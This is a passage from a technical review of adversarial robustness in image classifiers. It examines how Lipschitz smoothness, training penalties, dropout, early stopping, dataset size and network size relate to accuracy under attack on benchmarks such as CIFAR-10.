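The relationship is clearest for the larger MNIST network, where any method that gives a smaller constant than another also gives higher accuracy under attack. The overall pattern is similar on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The ordinary network had a constant of 149.8 and an accuracy of 2.7% under PGD, compared with 13.0 and 55.1% for adversarial training, and 5.2 and 58.1% for TRADES with β = 6.

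On Restricted ImageNet, making the network smoother stopped helping beyond a certain point. Raising β from 3 to 6 in TRADES halved the local Lipschitz constant, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 82% and clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.9%. Yang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and advise against making the constant as small as possible.

### Where smoother networks are less robust

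A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper objected that some of the results contradict the claimed relationship. On the small MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 gave the smallest local Lipschitz constant but a lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training (93.7% against 97.2%). Yang and colleagues explain that the TRADES penalty is too strong for such a small network, which underfits and misclassifies even some of the training images. The TRADES network's clean accuracy on the training set was 97.5%, compared with nearly 100% for adversarial training.

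Under attack, the TRADES network was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. Underfitting on clean images accounts for about half of this difference, because the TRADES network was already 1.8 points less accurate before any attack. The attack therefore changed more of the TRADES network's correct predictions, even though its local Lipschitz constant was only a third as large. This can happen if its margins were less than a third as large.

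The reviewer's other example was TRADES with β = 1 on Restricted ImageNet. Its local Lipschitz constant was 2,145, far larger than the 887 of gradient regularization and the 366 of robust self-training with β = 1. Yet its accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for gradient regularization and 79.3% for robust self-training. The 19-point lead over gradient regularization is substantial, while the 0.2-point lead over robust self-training is negligible, especially since Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

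CIFAR-10 also has exceptions, besides the two networks in the previous section that had similar constants but very different accuracy under attack. Within robust self-training, networks trained with a stronger penalty were more robust but less smooth. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2 increased accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from 38.2% to 39.3% and 40.1%, but also increased the constant from 20.6 to 22.9 and 24.0. These differences are small enough that a repeated run could change them.

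The result was more extreme on an artificial regression problem with 40 training points, which other researchers had designed to make adversarial training overfit. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training reduced the local Lipschitz constant from 1.29 to 0.54 but nearly doubled the mean squared error under attack, from 0.19 to 0.37. A function can change slowly with its input and still predict the wrong values. TRADES with β = 6 reduced the constant to 0.39 and the error under attack to 0.07.

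The certificate depends on the margin as well as the constant, so these cases are consistent with it. They show that the average constant alone is not enough to rank training methods.

### Are the networks smooth enough already?

The theorem about separated classes gives a standard for judging constants such as 26 or 13. The calculation in this subsection uses Yang and colleagues' measurements but is not in their paper.

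For a radius of r = 0.031, the function in the theorem has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/0.031, or about 32, and a margin of at least 2. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with gradient regularization, adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES all have average constants below 32. The networks are smoother than this comparison suggests, because the theorem's constant applies to each score separately, while the measured constant adds up the changes in all ten scores.

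With the measured constant K, an image is safe from perturbations of up to 0.031 if its margin exceeds 0.031 · K. This threshold is 0.81 for adversarial training and 0.40 for TRADES with β = 6. If every test image had the average constant and a margin of 2, both networks would be robust on all of them at this radius. But under PGD they failed on 56% and 51% of the test images, respectively.

The failures could still come from a minority of images with very large constants, but the average limits how many such images there can be. An attack within 0.031 can change the prediction on an image with a margin of 2 or more only if the constant at that image is at least 2/0.031, or 64.5. The average for TRADES with β = 6 is 13.1, so at most 13.1/64.5, or 20%, of the test images can have constants that large.

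PGD changed the network's correct predictions on 36% of all test images. At least 16% of the test set must therefore have been classified correctly with a margin below 2. The network misclassified another 15.5% without any attack, so those images had negative margins. Together, these two groups account for about 31 of the 51 percentage points of failures.

For adversarial training, the average local Lipschitz constant is 26.2, so up to 41% of the test images could have constants above 64.5. The attack changed the network's classification from right to wrong on 40% of the test images. These could all be images with constants above 64.5, given only the average. But the other 60% would then need an average constant of about 0.7, which is hard to believe for a network trained in the same way on all images.

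Insufficient margins on the test images probably explain much of the failure, and making the networks smoother on average would not by itself make those margins large enough. The same adversarially trained network withstood PGD on about 93% of its training images, so training can produce sufficient margins on images the network has seen.

The calculation treats the results of Yang and colleagues' ten-step search as the true constants, but the search gives only lower bounds. If the true average for TRADES were 26 instead of 13, up to 40% of the images could be steep enough to fail even with a margin of 2, and the argument would no longer prove that even one correctly classified image lacked that margin. Settling the question would require the margins themselves, which are unreported.

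The value of 2 is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. On Restricted ImageNet, the theorem's constant for a radius of 0.005 is 200, and every network in the table exceeds it. TRADES with β = 1 had a constant of 2,145. At that constant, an image needs a margin of 10.7 to be safe, yet the network classified 80% of the images correctly under attack. Either its margins were much larger than 2, or its average constant was inflated by a few images near which the network is very steep. Comparing a network's constant with 1/r therefore does not show whether the network is smooth enough.

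### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

The right weight for the smoothness penalty depends on the network. Wu and colleagues studied how this weight interacts with width, the number of channels in each layer. They introduced perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted class an attack cannot change, whether or not that class is correct.

The experiments used 34-layer wide residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and attacked with 20 PGD steps at a radius of 8/255. Each figure is an average over three runs. A width of 10 means ten times as many channels as a width of 1.

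| Width | Penalty weight β | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 18 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 18 | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the same penalty weight β, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable. With β = 6, the two effects cancelled out when the width doubled from 5 to 10, so robustness did not improve. The best weight was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. Earlier researchers had often chosen the weight on a small network and then used it on a wide one, where the penalty was too weak.

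Wu and colleagues relate the lower stability to local Lipschitz constants. They prove that the gradient norm of the loss within the ball is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H is the depth. Quadrupling the width doubles this upper bound, but that does not prove that wider networks are steeper. The proof also assumes that training moves the weights very little from their random starting values. However, when they measured the largest gradient norm of the loss during ten attack steps throughout training, it was generally larger in wider networks.

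In their comparison, Yang and colleagues also used networks of width 10 and tried no weight above 6, so a stronger penalty might have made their TRADES networks more robust. The gain would probably have been small, because in Wu and colleagues' experiments at width 10, tripling the weight from 6 to 18 raised accuracy under attack by only 2.2 percentage points, leaving it more than 40 points below 100%.

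The gain in robust accuracy was so small because the higher weight also increased the share of images that were wrong but stable, meaning that an attack could not change the prediction. At width 10, this share rose from 13.1% to 15.6%, which offset about half of the drop in correct but unstable images, from 30.7% to 25.8%.

Wu and colleagues avoid a separate search for each width by having the training program adjust the penalty's weight, keeping the ratio between the clean loss and the penalty close to the one that worked best on a small network. At width 10, this led to a weight of 16.4 and an accuracy of 56.5% under PGD. The method took 50 hours of GPU time, including tuning the small network, compared with 192 hours for trying six weights by hand. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network.

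### Penalties on layers and on random neighbours

More recent methods are designed to reduce sensitivity without running an attack at every training step. Many penalize the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. *DREG* (2026) applies such a penalty layer by layer, multiplying the size of each neuron's weights by the slope of its activation function at the current input, so a ReLU that outputs zero adds nothing to the penalty. This makes the penalty more local than a limit on the layer norms. But it treats each layer separately, so it doesn't account for cases where two layers stretch changes in different directions and partly cancel each other's effect.

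Transformers need different treatment because their attention layers multiply inputs by weights that depend on the inputs. Luo and colleagues describe JaSMin, a method that Yudin and colleagues proposed in 2025. It penalizes the Jacobian of the softmax, the function that turns a list of numbers into attention weights. For two weights, p and 1 − p, the norm of this Jacobian is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the weights are equal and is close to zero when nearly all the attention goes to one item. The penalty therefore discourages the attention weights that a small change in the input can shift most easily.

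*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) makes optimization more reliable for networks with one hidden layer by replacing the training problem with a convex one, which standard software can solve to its global optimum. Given an already trained network, the method is guaranteed to return one that scores at least as well on the objective. On some regression datasets, the new network was more accurate and more robust. The experiments did not cover classification or deep networks.

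A less compute-intensive approach is to add random noise to each training image and penalize the change in the output. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) argues that this amounts to a Jacobian penalty. For small noise ν, the output changes by approximately Jν, where J is the Jacobian at the image. If every entry of ν has standard deviation σ, the average squared change is σ²‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of J. This sum is at least the square of J's largest singular value, so reducing it to zero would also make the function flat at that image.

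But like gradient regularization, training with random noise controls only the slope at the training image. It also reveals little about the worst direction, because the noise's effects on a score mostly cancel (see the first section).

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) measures how well such a penalty works. Its classifier uses a network φ to turn an image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It assigns the image to the class whose prototype, a learned example image, has the nearest embedding. If an embedding can move a distance e without changing the class, and φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L around the image, then the prediction stays the same for image changes of up to e/L.

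To keep L small, they draw one noisy neighbour x′ of each training image x and add to the loss

max( 0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L² · ‖x − x′‖² )

The penalty is zero when φ multiplies the distance by at most L. The experiments used L = 0.032 and varied the weight of the penalty. The table gives the share of sampled pairs that exceeded this limit, followed by clean accuracy. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet.

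| Penalty weight | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% / 98.5% | 100% / 78.1% | 98% / 76.4% |
| 10 | 25% / 98.3% | 95% / 75.5% | 55% / 66.5% |
| 100 | 4% / 98.1% | 40% / 67.0% | 13% / 30.7% |

On MNIST, a strong penalty enforced the limit on nearly all pairs with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 40% of pairs still violated the limit at the highest penalty weight, although clean accuracy had fallen by 11 percentage points. Khan and colleagues measured these violations on the training images and in random directions, where the limit is easier to satisfy than under an attack on new images. A penalty can therefore fall far short even where training applies it.

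However, the size of the shortfall depends on their choice of L. They chose a very strict limit, and reducing it from 0.032 to 0 made almost no difference to training. Ordinary training hardly ever violated a limit of 0.7 or more. A smaller L does not guarantee more robustness, since shrinking all the embeddings reduces e as well as L.

For the main comparison, they used a weight of 10. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, while all the networks without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The penalty had less effect on CIFAR-10. The prototype classifier with the penalty was the most accurate under PGD, but under a different attack, which minimizes the change needed to cause a misclassification, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

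Khan and colleagues also combined the same embeddings with two linear classifiers. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty made the resulting classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10, reporting a clear gain at small radii in one place and no gain in another. They did not run AutoAttack, and their PGD attack used only one random start. In preliminary experiments, they mistakenly included the smoothness penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase. This weakened the attack and made the networks appear much more robust than they were.

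## Why smoothness on training data does not carry over to test data

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. They see this gap as one of two reasons why trained networks fall short of what the theorem on separated classes allows. The other is that training methods do not make the scores smooth enough.

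### Generalization gaps

A generalization gap is a network's accuracy on the training images minus its accuracy on the test images. The table gives the gaps Yang and colleagues calculated for CIFAR-10, in percentage points, for clean images and for images under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Clean gap | Gap under attack | Accuracy under attack, training | Accuracy under attack, test |
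|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient regularization | 14.2 | 3.9 | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| LLR | 8.6 | 4.5 | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial training | 16.3 | 49.9 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Robust self-training (β = 2) | 15.9 | 43.5 | 85.3% | 41.8% |
| TRADES (β = 3) | 14.2 | 47.7 | 94.3% | 46.6% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 14.5 | 42.7 | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Under attack, the ordinary network has no gap between training and test accuracy because it misclassifies every image in both sets, so a small gap is not a merit in itself. Yang and colleagues write that ordinary training, gradient regularization and LLR generalize much better than the three more robust methods. Under attack, this is mainly because these networks have little robustness even on the training images. On clean images, the gap for gradient regularization is about as large as those for TRADES.

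For adversarial training, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack has two parts. Before any attack, the network's error rate is 16.3 percentage points higher on the test images than on the training images. The attack then changes a correct prediction on 40.0% of the test images, compared with 6.4% of the training images, which adds 33.6 points. Two thirds of the gap therefore comes from predictions that are correct at first but change under attack.

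Yang and colleagues report Lipschitz constants only for test images, so their results cannot be used to determine whether the scores are steeper around test images than around training images. The results do show that robust accuracy does not carry over to test data. Smaller margins on the test images could also cause the instability, as the calculation in the previous section suggested.

The gaps are much smaller on some other datasets. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training has a gap of 5.9 points on clean images and 8.2 points under attack. On MNIST, with the larger network, the gaps are 0.5 and 1.9 points. Restricted ImageNet has five times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but its perturbation radius is also far smaller relative to the distance between classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more data.

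### Why linear classifiers behave differently

For a linear classifier, a small Lipschitz constant helps generalization. Suppose that the score w · x is positive for one class and negative for the other, and that every training input must score at least 1 or at most −1, depending on its class. The Lipschitz constant is the norm of w, so every training input is at least 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary. Reducing the norm from 10 to 2 increases this minimum distance from 0.1 to 0.5. Support vector machines choose the w with the smallest norm that meets the requirement, and a boundary far from the training data tends to classify new data better.

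Yang and colleagues found the opposite in neural networks, where the methods that made the scores smoothest also had large generalization gaps. One likely reason is that a network can be flat around each training image and steep elsewhere. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so making it less steep at the training inputs also makes it less steep at new ones.

New images are far from the regions that the training methods search. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with ten random labels, the average ℓ∞ distance from a test image to the nearest differently labelled training image was 0.475, about fifteen times the perturbation radius of 0.031. With random labels, that image is usually the nearest training image of any kind, so the figure estimates how far test images are from the training set. Robustness on a test image therefore depends on how the network extends what it has learned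 to the space between training images, where the training objectives control its behaviour only indirectly.

A bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space brings a network closer to the linear case. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that, for classifiers with such a bound, training loss approaches the loss on new data as the training set grows. But it gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show whether 50,000 images are enough.

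### The dropout experiment

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. At each training step, dropout randomly switches off a share of the network's neurons (0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10), which makes the network less dependent on particular combinations of them. All neurons are active during testing. Each cell in the table gives the value without dropout, then the value with it.

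| Dataset and method | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, test | Accuracy under attack, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 149.8 → 152.4 | 95.9% → 96.7% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 3.5% → 2.7% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 16.5 → 11.7 | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 79.9% → 64.4% |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 23.2 → 17.6 | 92.4% → 95.2% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 87.4% → 66.5% |
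| SVHN, TRADES (β = 3) | 10.2 → 5.0 | 91.9% → 94.1% | 54.4% → 62.4% | 87.7% → 70.3% |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 6) | 5.2 → 3.3 | 91.8% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 63.2% | 82.0% → 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 26.2 → 31.6 | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 93.5% → 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 23.8 → 34.5 | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 85.3% → 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 3) | 22.4 → 14.7 | 85.6% → 86.4% | 46.6% → 49.0% | 94.3% → 84.0% |
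| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 13.1 → 8.1 | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 91.2% → 78.8% |

Dropout worked best on SVHN, where it raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 by 8 percentage points under attack and also improved its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the TRADES networks more robust but the other two slightly less robust. The pattern was the same under the stronger multi-targeted attack.

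Yang and colleagues say in summary that dropout lowers the local Lipschitz constant of all methods, but in their own CIFAR-10 measurements the constant rose by a fifth for adversarial training and by almost half for robust self-training. Elsewhere, they limit the claim for CIFAR-10 to TRADES, which matches the data.

In all nine rows, the constant and the accuracy under attack on the test images changed in opposite directions. This is better evidence for a link between smoothness and robustness than the comparison between methods, because each row compares two networks trained with the same objective. However, Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some of the changes are small.

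The gaps narrowed in large part because accuracy on the training images fell. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, the gap under attack shrank from 33.3 to 7.9 points because accuracy rose by 8.0 points on the test images and fell by 17.4 points on the training images. For adversarial training and robust self-training on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank only because training accuracy fell, so a narrower gap does not prove that a network is more robust.

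### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training can also reduce robustness if it runs for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the accuracy of networks under attack throughout training. After a certain point, further training kept raising this accuracy on the training images but lowered it on the test images, an effect they call robust overfitting. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or stays level even after the network fits every training image.

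On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), and had fallen to 48.6% by the end. Other datasets showed the same decline:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
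| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when the network was most robust. Using the test images to choose that point would bias the test result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. With an 18-layer residual network, this gave 53.1% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 53.3% at the best point on the test set.

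Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES over adversarial training. Its developers had reported 56.6% accuracy under attack, but Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping early. In their run, TRADES reached 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%. Adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack as the original TRADES evaluation.

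Other remedies did less well when training ran to the end. Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights in two ways, hiding a random patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. The resulting networks had between 44.8% and 51.2% accuracy under attack. Larger networks were more robust both at their best point in training and at the end, but their robustness still declined between the two. Robust overfitting is therefore not simply a result of having too many weights.

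Yang and colleagues' published paper does not test early stopping, although two NeurIPS reviewers asked for a comparison with dropout. Rice and colleagues did not try dropout, so their paper lacks this comparison too. Yang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 120 passes through the data and lowered the learning rate three times, so some of these networks may have been trained past the point where they performed best on test data. In that case, dropout may only have undone damage that early stopping would have prevented.

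Their most robust CIFAR-10 network with dropout had 52.3% accuracy under PGD, below the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues reached with adversarial training and early stopping. The architectures and training settings differed, so early stopping may not explain the whole gap.

However, robust overfitting explains only a small part of the shortfall. It raised the failure rate of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 8 percentage points, but even at its best the network failed on 43% of the test images.

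### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified every training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. They asked whether 50,000 training images might be too few. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem where one training input is enough for high clean accuracy but not for high robust accuracy.

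Inputs have d features and belong to one of two classes. The first class is a cloud of points centred at a vector θ, and the second is a cloud centred at −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Every feature also has random noise, with a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A simple learning algorithm estimates θ by averaging the training inputs, after reversing the signs of those from the second class. Its classifier outputs the sign of ŵ · x, where ŵ is the estimate. An outline of the argument shows why robustness takes more data:

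1. For a new input from the first class, ŵ · x is about d on average. The noise mostly cancels over the d features, so the sign is nearly always correct, even if ŵ comes from a single training input.
2. An attacker who may change every feature by ε can lower ŵ · x by ε times the ℓ1 norm of ŵ. Nothing cancels in this norm, because it adds up absolute values.
3. With one training input, most of the ℓ1 norm comes from noise, and its size is about 0.8σd. The attack succeeds on most inputs when 0.8σε is larger than 1.
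4. With n training inputs, the noise in each entry of ŵ shrinks to σ/√n. To make the attack fail, n must grow in proportion to ε²σ², which means in proportion to ε²√d when σ is as large as the model allows.

An invented example has 10,000 features, entries of θ equal to 1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The attacker can therefore change each feature by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

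| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
| 4 | almost 100% | about 30% |
| 10 | almost 100% | over 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can do much better than averaging. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust accuracy of any algorithm is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. In the proof, they draw θ at random. Given the training data, θ then follows a normal distribution centred on an estimate, and when n is small, every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same perturbation works against every algorithm, which may help explain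 why adversarial examples carry over between networks.

The two clouds overlap slightly, so the classes are not r-separated. But accuracy and robustness do not conflict here, as they did in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. A classifier that used the true θ would be almost perfect on both, and only the lack of data prevents an algorithm from finding it.

The amount of data needed for robustness can differ greatly between problems that are equally easy without an attacker. In a second construction by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either 1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single training input is still enough when there is an attacker. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference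 on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks always needed more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 images when its additional training set is included, clean accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

### Separated classes that no algorithm can learn robustly

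In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove a similar result for classes that are far apart. In their construction, each input has d − 1 large features, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. A fixed but arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to every combination of these features. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

An algorithm that uses only the last feature has 100% clean accuracy without any training data, but an attacker can erase that feature. A robust classifier has to use the large features, which can be related to the label by any rule. For a training set of 50,000 inputs, Prach and Lampert would choose d = 23, which gives 22 large features and about 4.2 million combinations of them. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and an algorithm can only guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over all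 rules, robust accuracy is below 51%.

These classes satisfy Yang and colleagues' condition. Two inputs with different labels must differ in at least one large feature, which puts them at least 2 apart, so r is 1. The theorem implies that some classifier is perfectly robust to every perturbation smaller than 1, yet no algorithm can find it from 50,000 examples. Separation of the whole distribution therefore does not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned from the available examples, even when an accurate one is easy to learn.

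Prach and Lampert also prove that enough training data solves the problem. If some classifier is perfectly robust up to an ℓ∞ radius δ on inputs between 0 and 1, then a nearest-neighbour classifier has at least 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, given 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d training inputs. For CIFAR-10, with input dimension d = 3,072 and δ = 0.106, that is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros. The bound covers the worst possible distribution, and photographs have far more structure than that, so the bound is not a realistic estimate of how many images a network needs.

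The construction partly resembles CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert found directions in image space along which the images hardly vary, so a small perturbation can overwrite the differences. Networks given only these directions still classified the images well. Ordinary networks can therefore use information that robust networks have to ignore, which makes robust classification harder to learn.

### Measured gains from more data

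Prach and Lampert varied the size of the training set for networks whose architecture limits the Lipschitz constant to 1. More data reliably raised robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they conclude that robust performance depends mainly on the amount of training data.

The networks in these experiments could also fit the training data robustly, so Prach and Lampert rule out the architecture as the main obstacle. Earlier work on such networks had reached a different conclusion. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) describes fitting the training data as a bigger challenge than generalizing, and Hu, Leino and colleagues found in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) that the leading methods tended to underfit.

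Network size and training time may explain the disagreement. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that as its Lipschitz-bounded network was enlarged, clean accuracy continued to rise but certified accuracy fell. The paper attributes the fall to robust overfitting on a small dataset and adds generated images to counter it. More data helps little when a network is too small for its task and underfits, but once the network is large enough, the amount of data can limit its performance.

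Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the data for adversarial training. This was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, raising accuracy under attack from 53.3% to 59.8%. But accuracy fluctuated strongly between passes through the data and averaged 52.9% at the end of training, so part of the gain comes from choosing the best moment to stop.

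Bartoldson and colleagues went much further with generated images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images each, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Less realistic generated images increase both B and E.

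The fit implies that the previous record holder was too large for the data it used. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, had 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the earlier network with 267 million weights. The largest run, which used 300 million different generated images, produced the network that still led RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.7%.

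Even with perfectly realistic generated images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network took somewhat more than 10^21 operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve by a factor of almost a billion. A better training method could also change the curve.

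The researchers attribute the limit to attacked images that no longer fit their labels. In the small human study mentioned in the first section, three of them classified the 2,629 attacked images on which the best network had failed. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, and leaving these out raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Invalid images therefore account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points by which the network falls short of perfect accuracy.

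The gains from training on generated images complicate the explanation that CIFAR-10 has too little data. A generator trained only on the 50,000 training images cannot add information about the classes beyond what those images and its own design contain. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every procedure that starts from a given sample, including one that first trains a generator. The gains suggest that earlier methods did not use all the information in the 50,000 images.

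## How large a network a smooth solution needs

Yang and colleagues' theorem proves that a smooth and robust score function exists when the classes are separated. But that function depends on the distance from an image to every input that each class could contain, while a network must compute its scores with a fixed number of weights. If no network of practical size can approximate such a function, better training methods and more images will not be enough.

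Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for low robust accuracy. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) respond in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* with the conjecture that the networks lack expressive power, meaning that no choice of weights would make a network of the usual size robust on new images.

### Fitting the training images

Li and colleagues prove that, for a training set of n inputs with d values each, some ReLU network with about n·d weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, has 100% robust accuracy on that set. The theorem assumes two classes at least 2r apart and a perturbation radius ε below r/2. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n·d is about 154 million. Its separation (r = 0.106) and the usual radius (ε = 0.031) meet the distance conditions, but it has ten classes and the theorem covers only two.

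Li and colleagues cite a result by Vardi and colleagues that about √n weights are enough to fit separated inputs when there is no attacker. For CIFAR-10, that is a few hundred weights before logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether a robust fit needs n·d weights. Li and colleagues' lower bound is only about √(n·d), or 12,000 weights for CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) point out in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that a network with about a million weights can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, so these images seem to need far fewer than n·d.

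### Classifying every possible input

To be robust on new images, a network has to handle every input the classes could contain. Li and colleagues prove that about (r − ε)^(−d) weights are always enough. Such a network works much like a table that divides the space of images into cubes with sides of r − ε and stores a value of the smooth function for each. For CIFAR-10, the side is 0.075, so the number of weights has more than 3,400 digits.

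A smaller network might do equally well, so the lower bound is the important result. Li and colleagues first show that separated classes can require a number of weights exponential in d. This is true even without an attacker, because the boundary between two separated classes can be extremely intricate. But ordinary networks classify clean photographs well, so photographs cannot be that difficult to classify.

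Their main theorem therefore concerns classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The construction uses the same trick as Prach and Lampert's, in which a tiny feature matches the label and an attacker can erase it:

1. Let each of the first d − 1 features take one of K evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, at least 2r apart. This gives a grid of K^(d−1) points.
2. Assign one of two labels to each grid point by any rule.
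3. Set the last feature slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below 1/2 for the other. The last feature alone now determines the class, and inputs from different classes are still at least 2r apart because they occupy different grid points.
4. An attacker can move the last feature to exactly 1/2. A robust classifier therefore has to work out the label from the grid point.
5. Suppose that M weights are enough for every possible rule. Li and colleagues combine all of these networks into a single design with about M³ weights, which can produce every labelling of the grid.
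6. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For this design it is at least K^(d−1). But the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most roughly the square of its number of weights, so M⁶ must be at least about K^(d−1).

The network therefore needs at least about K^((d−1)/6) weights. With K = 5, that is 3,125 weights for 31 features, 10 million for 61 features and 95 trillion for 121 features, ignoring constants. Allowing the network some errors does not help much. If it may fail on 10% of the grid points, a counting argument shows that its VC dimension must still be at least 5% of K^(d−1). The theorem also covers other models whose VC dimension grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of parameters.

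With the separation and dimension of CIFAR-10, K is 4 and the bound exceeds 10^300 weights. This worst-case result shows that for any smaller network size, there is at least one labelling rule that no network of that size can follow robustly. The rule separating cats from dogs may not be such a rule. Under a typical hard rule, neighbouring grid points have unrelated labels, so changing one colour value by a quarter of its range would switch the label between cat and dog about half the time. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread over the whole grid, while photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

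### Data with few effective dimensions

Li and colleagues address the last point by assuming that the inputs lie on a manifold, a curved surface inside the d-dimensional space. Its dimension, k, is the number of independent ways an image can vary. They prove that the required number of weights is then exponential in k rather than d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. They also prove that for some pairs of classes on the manifold, the number must be exponential in k.

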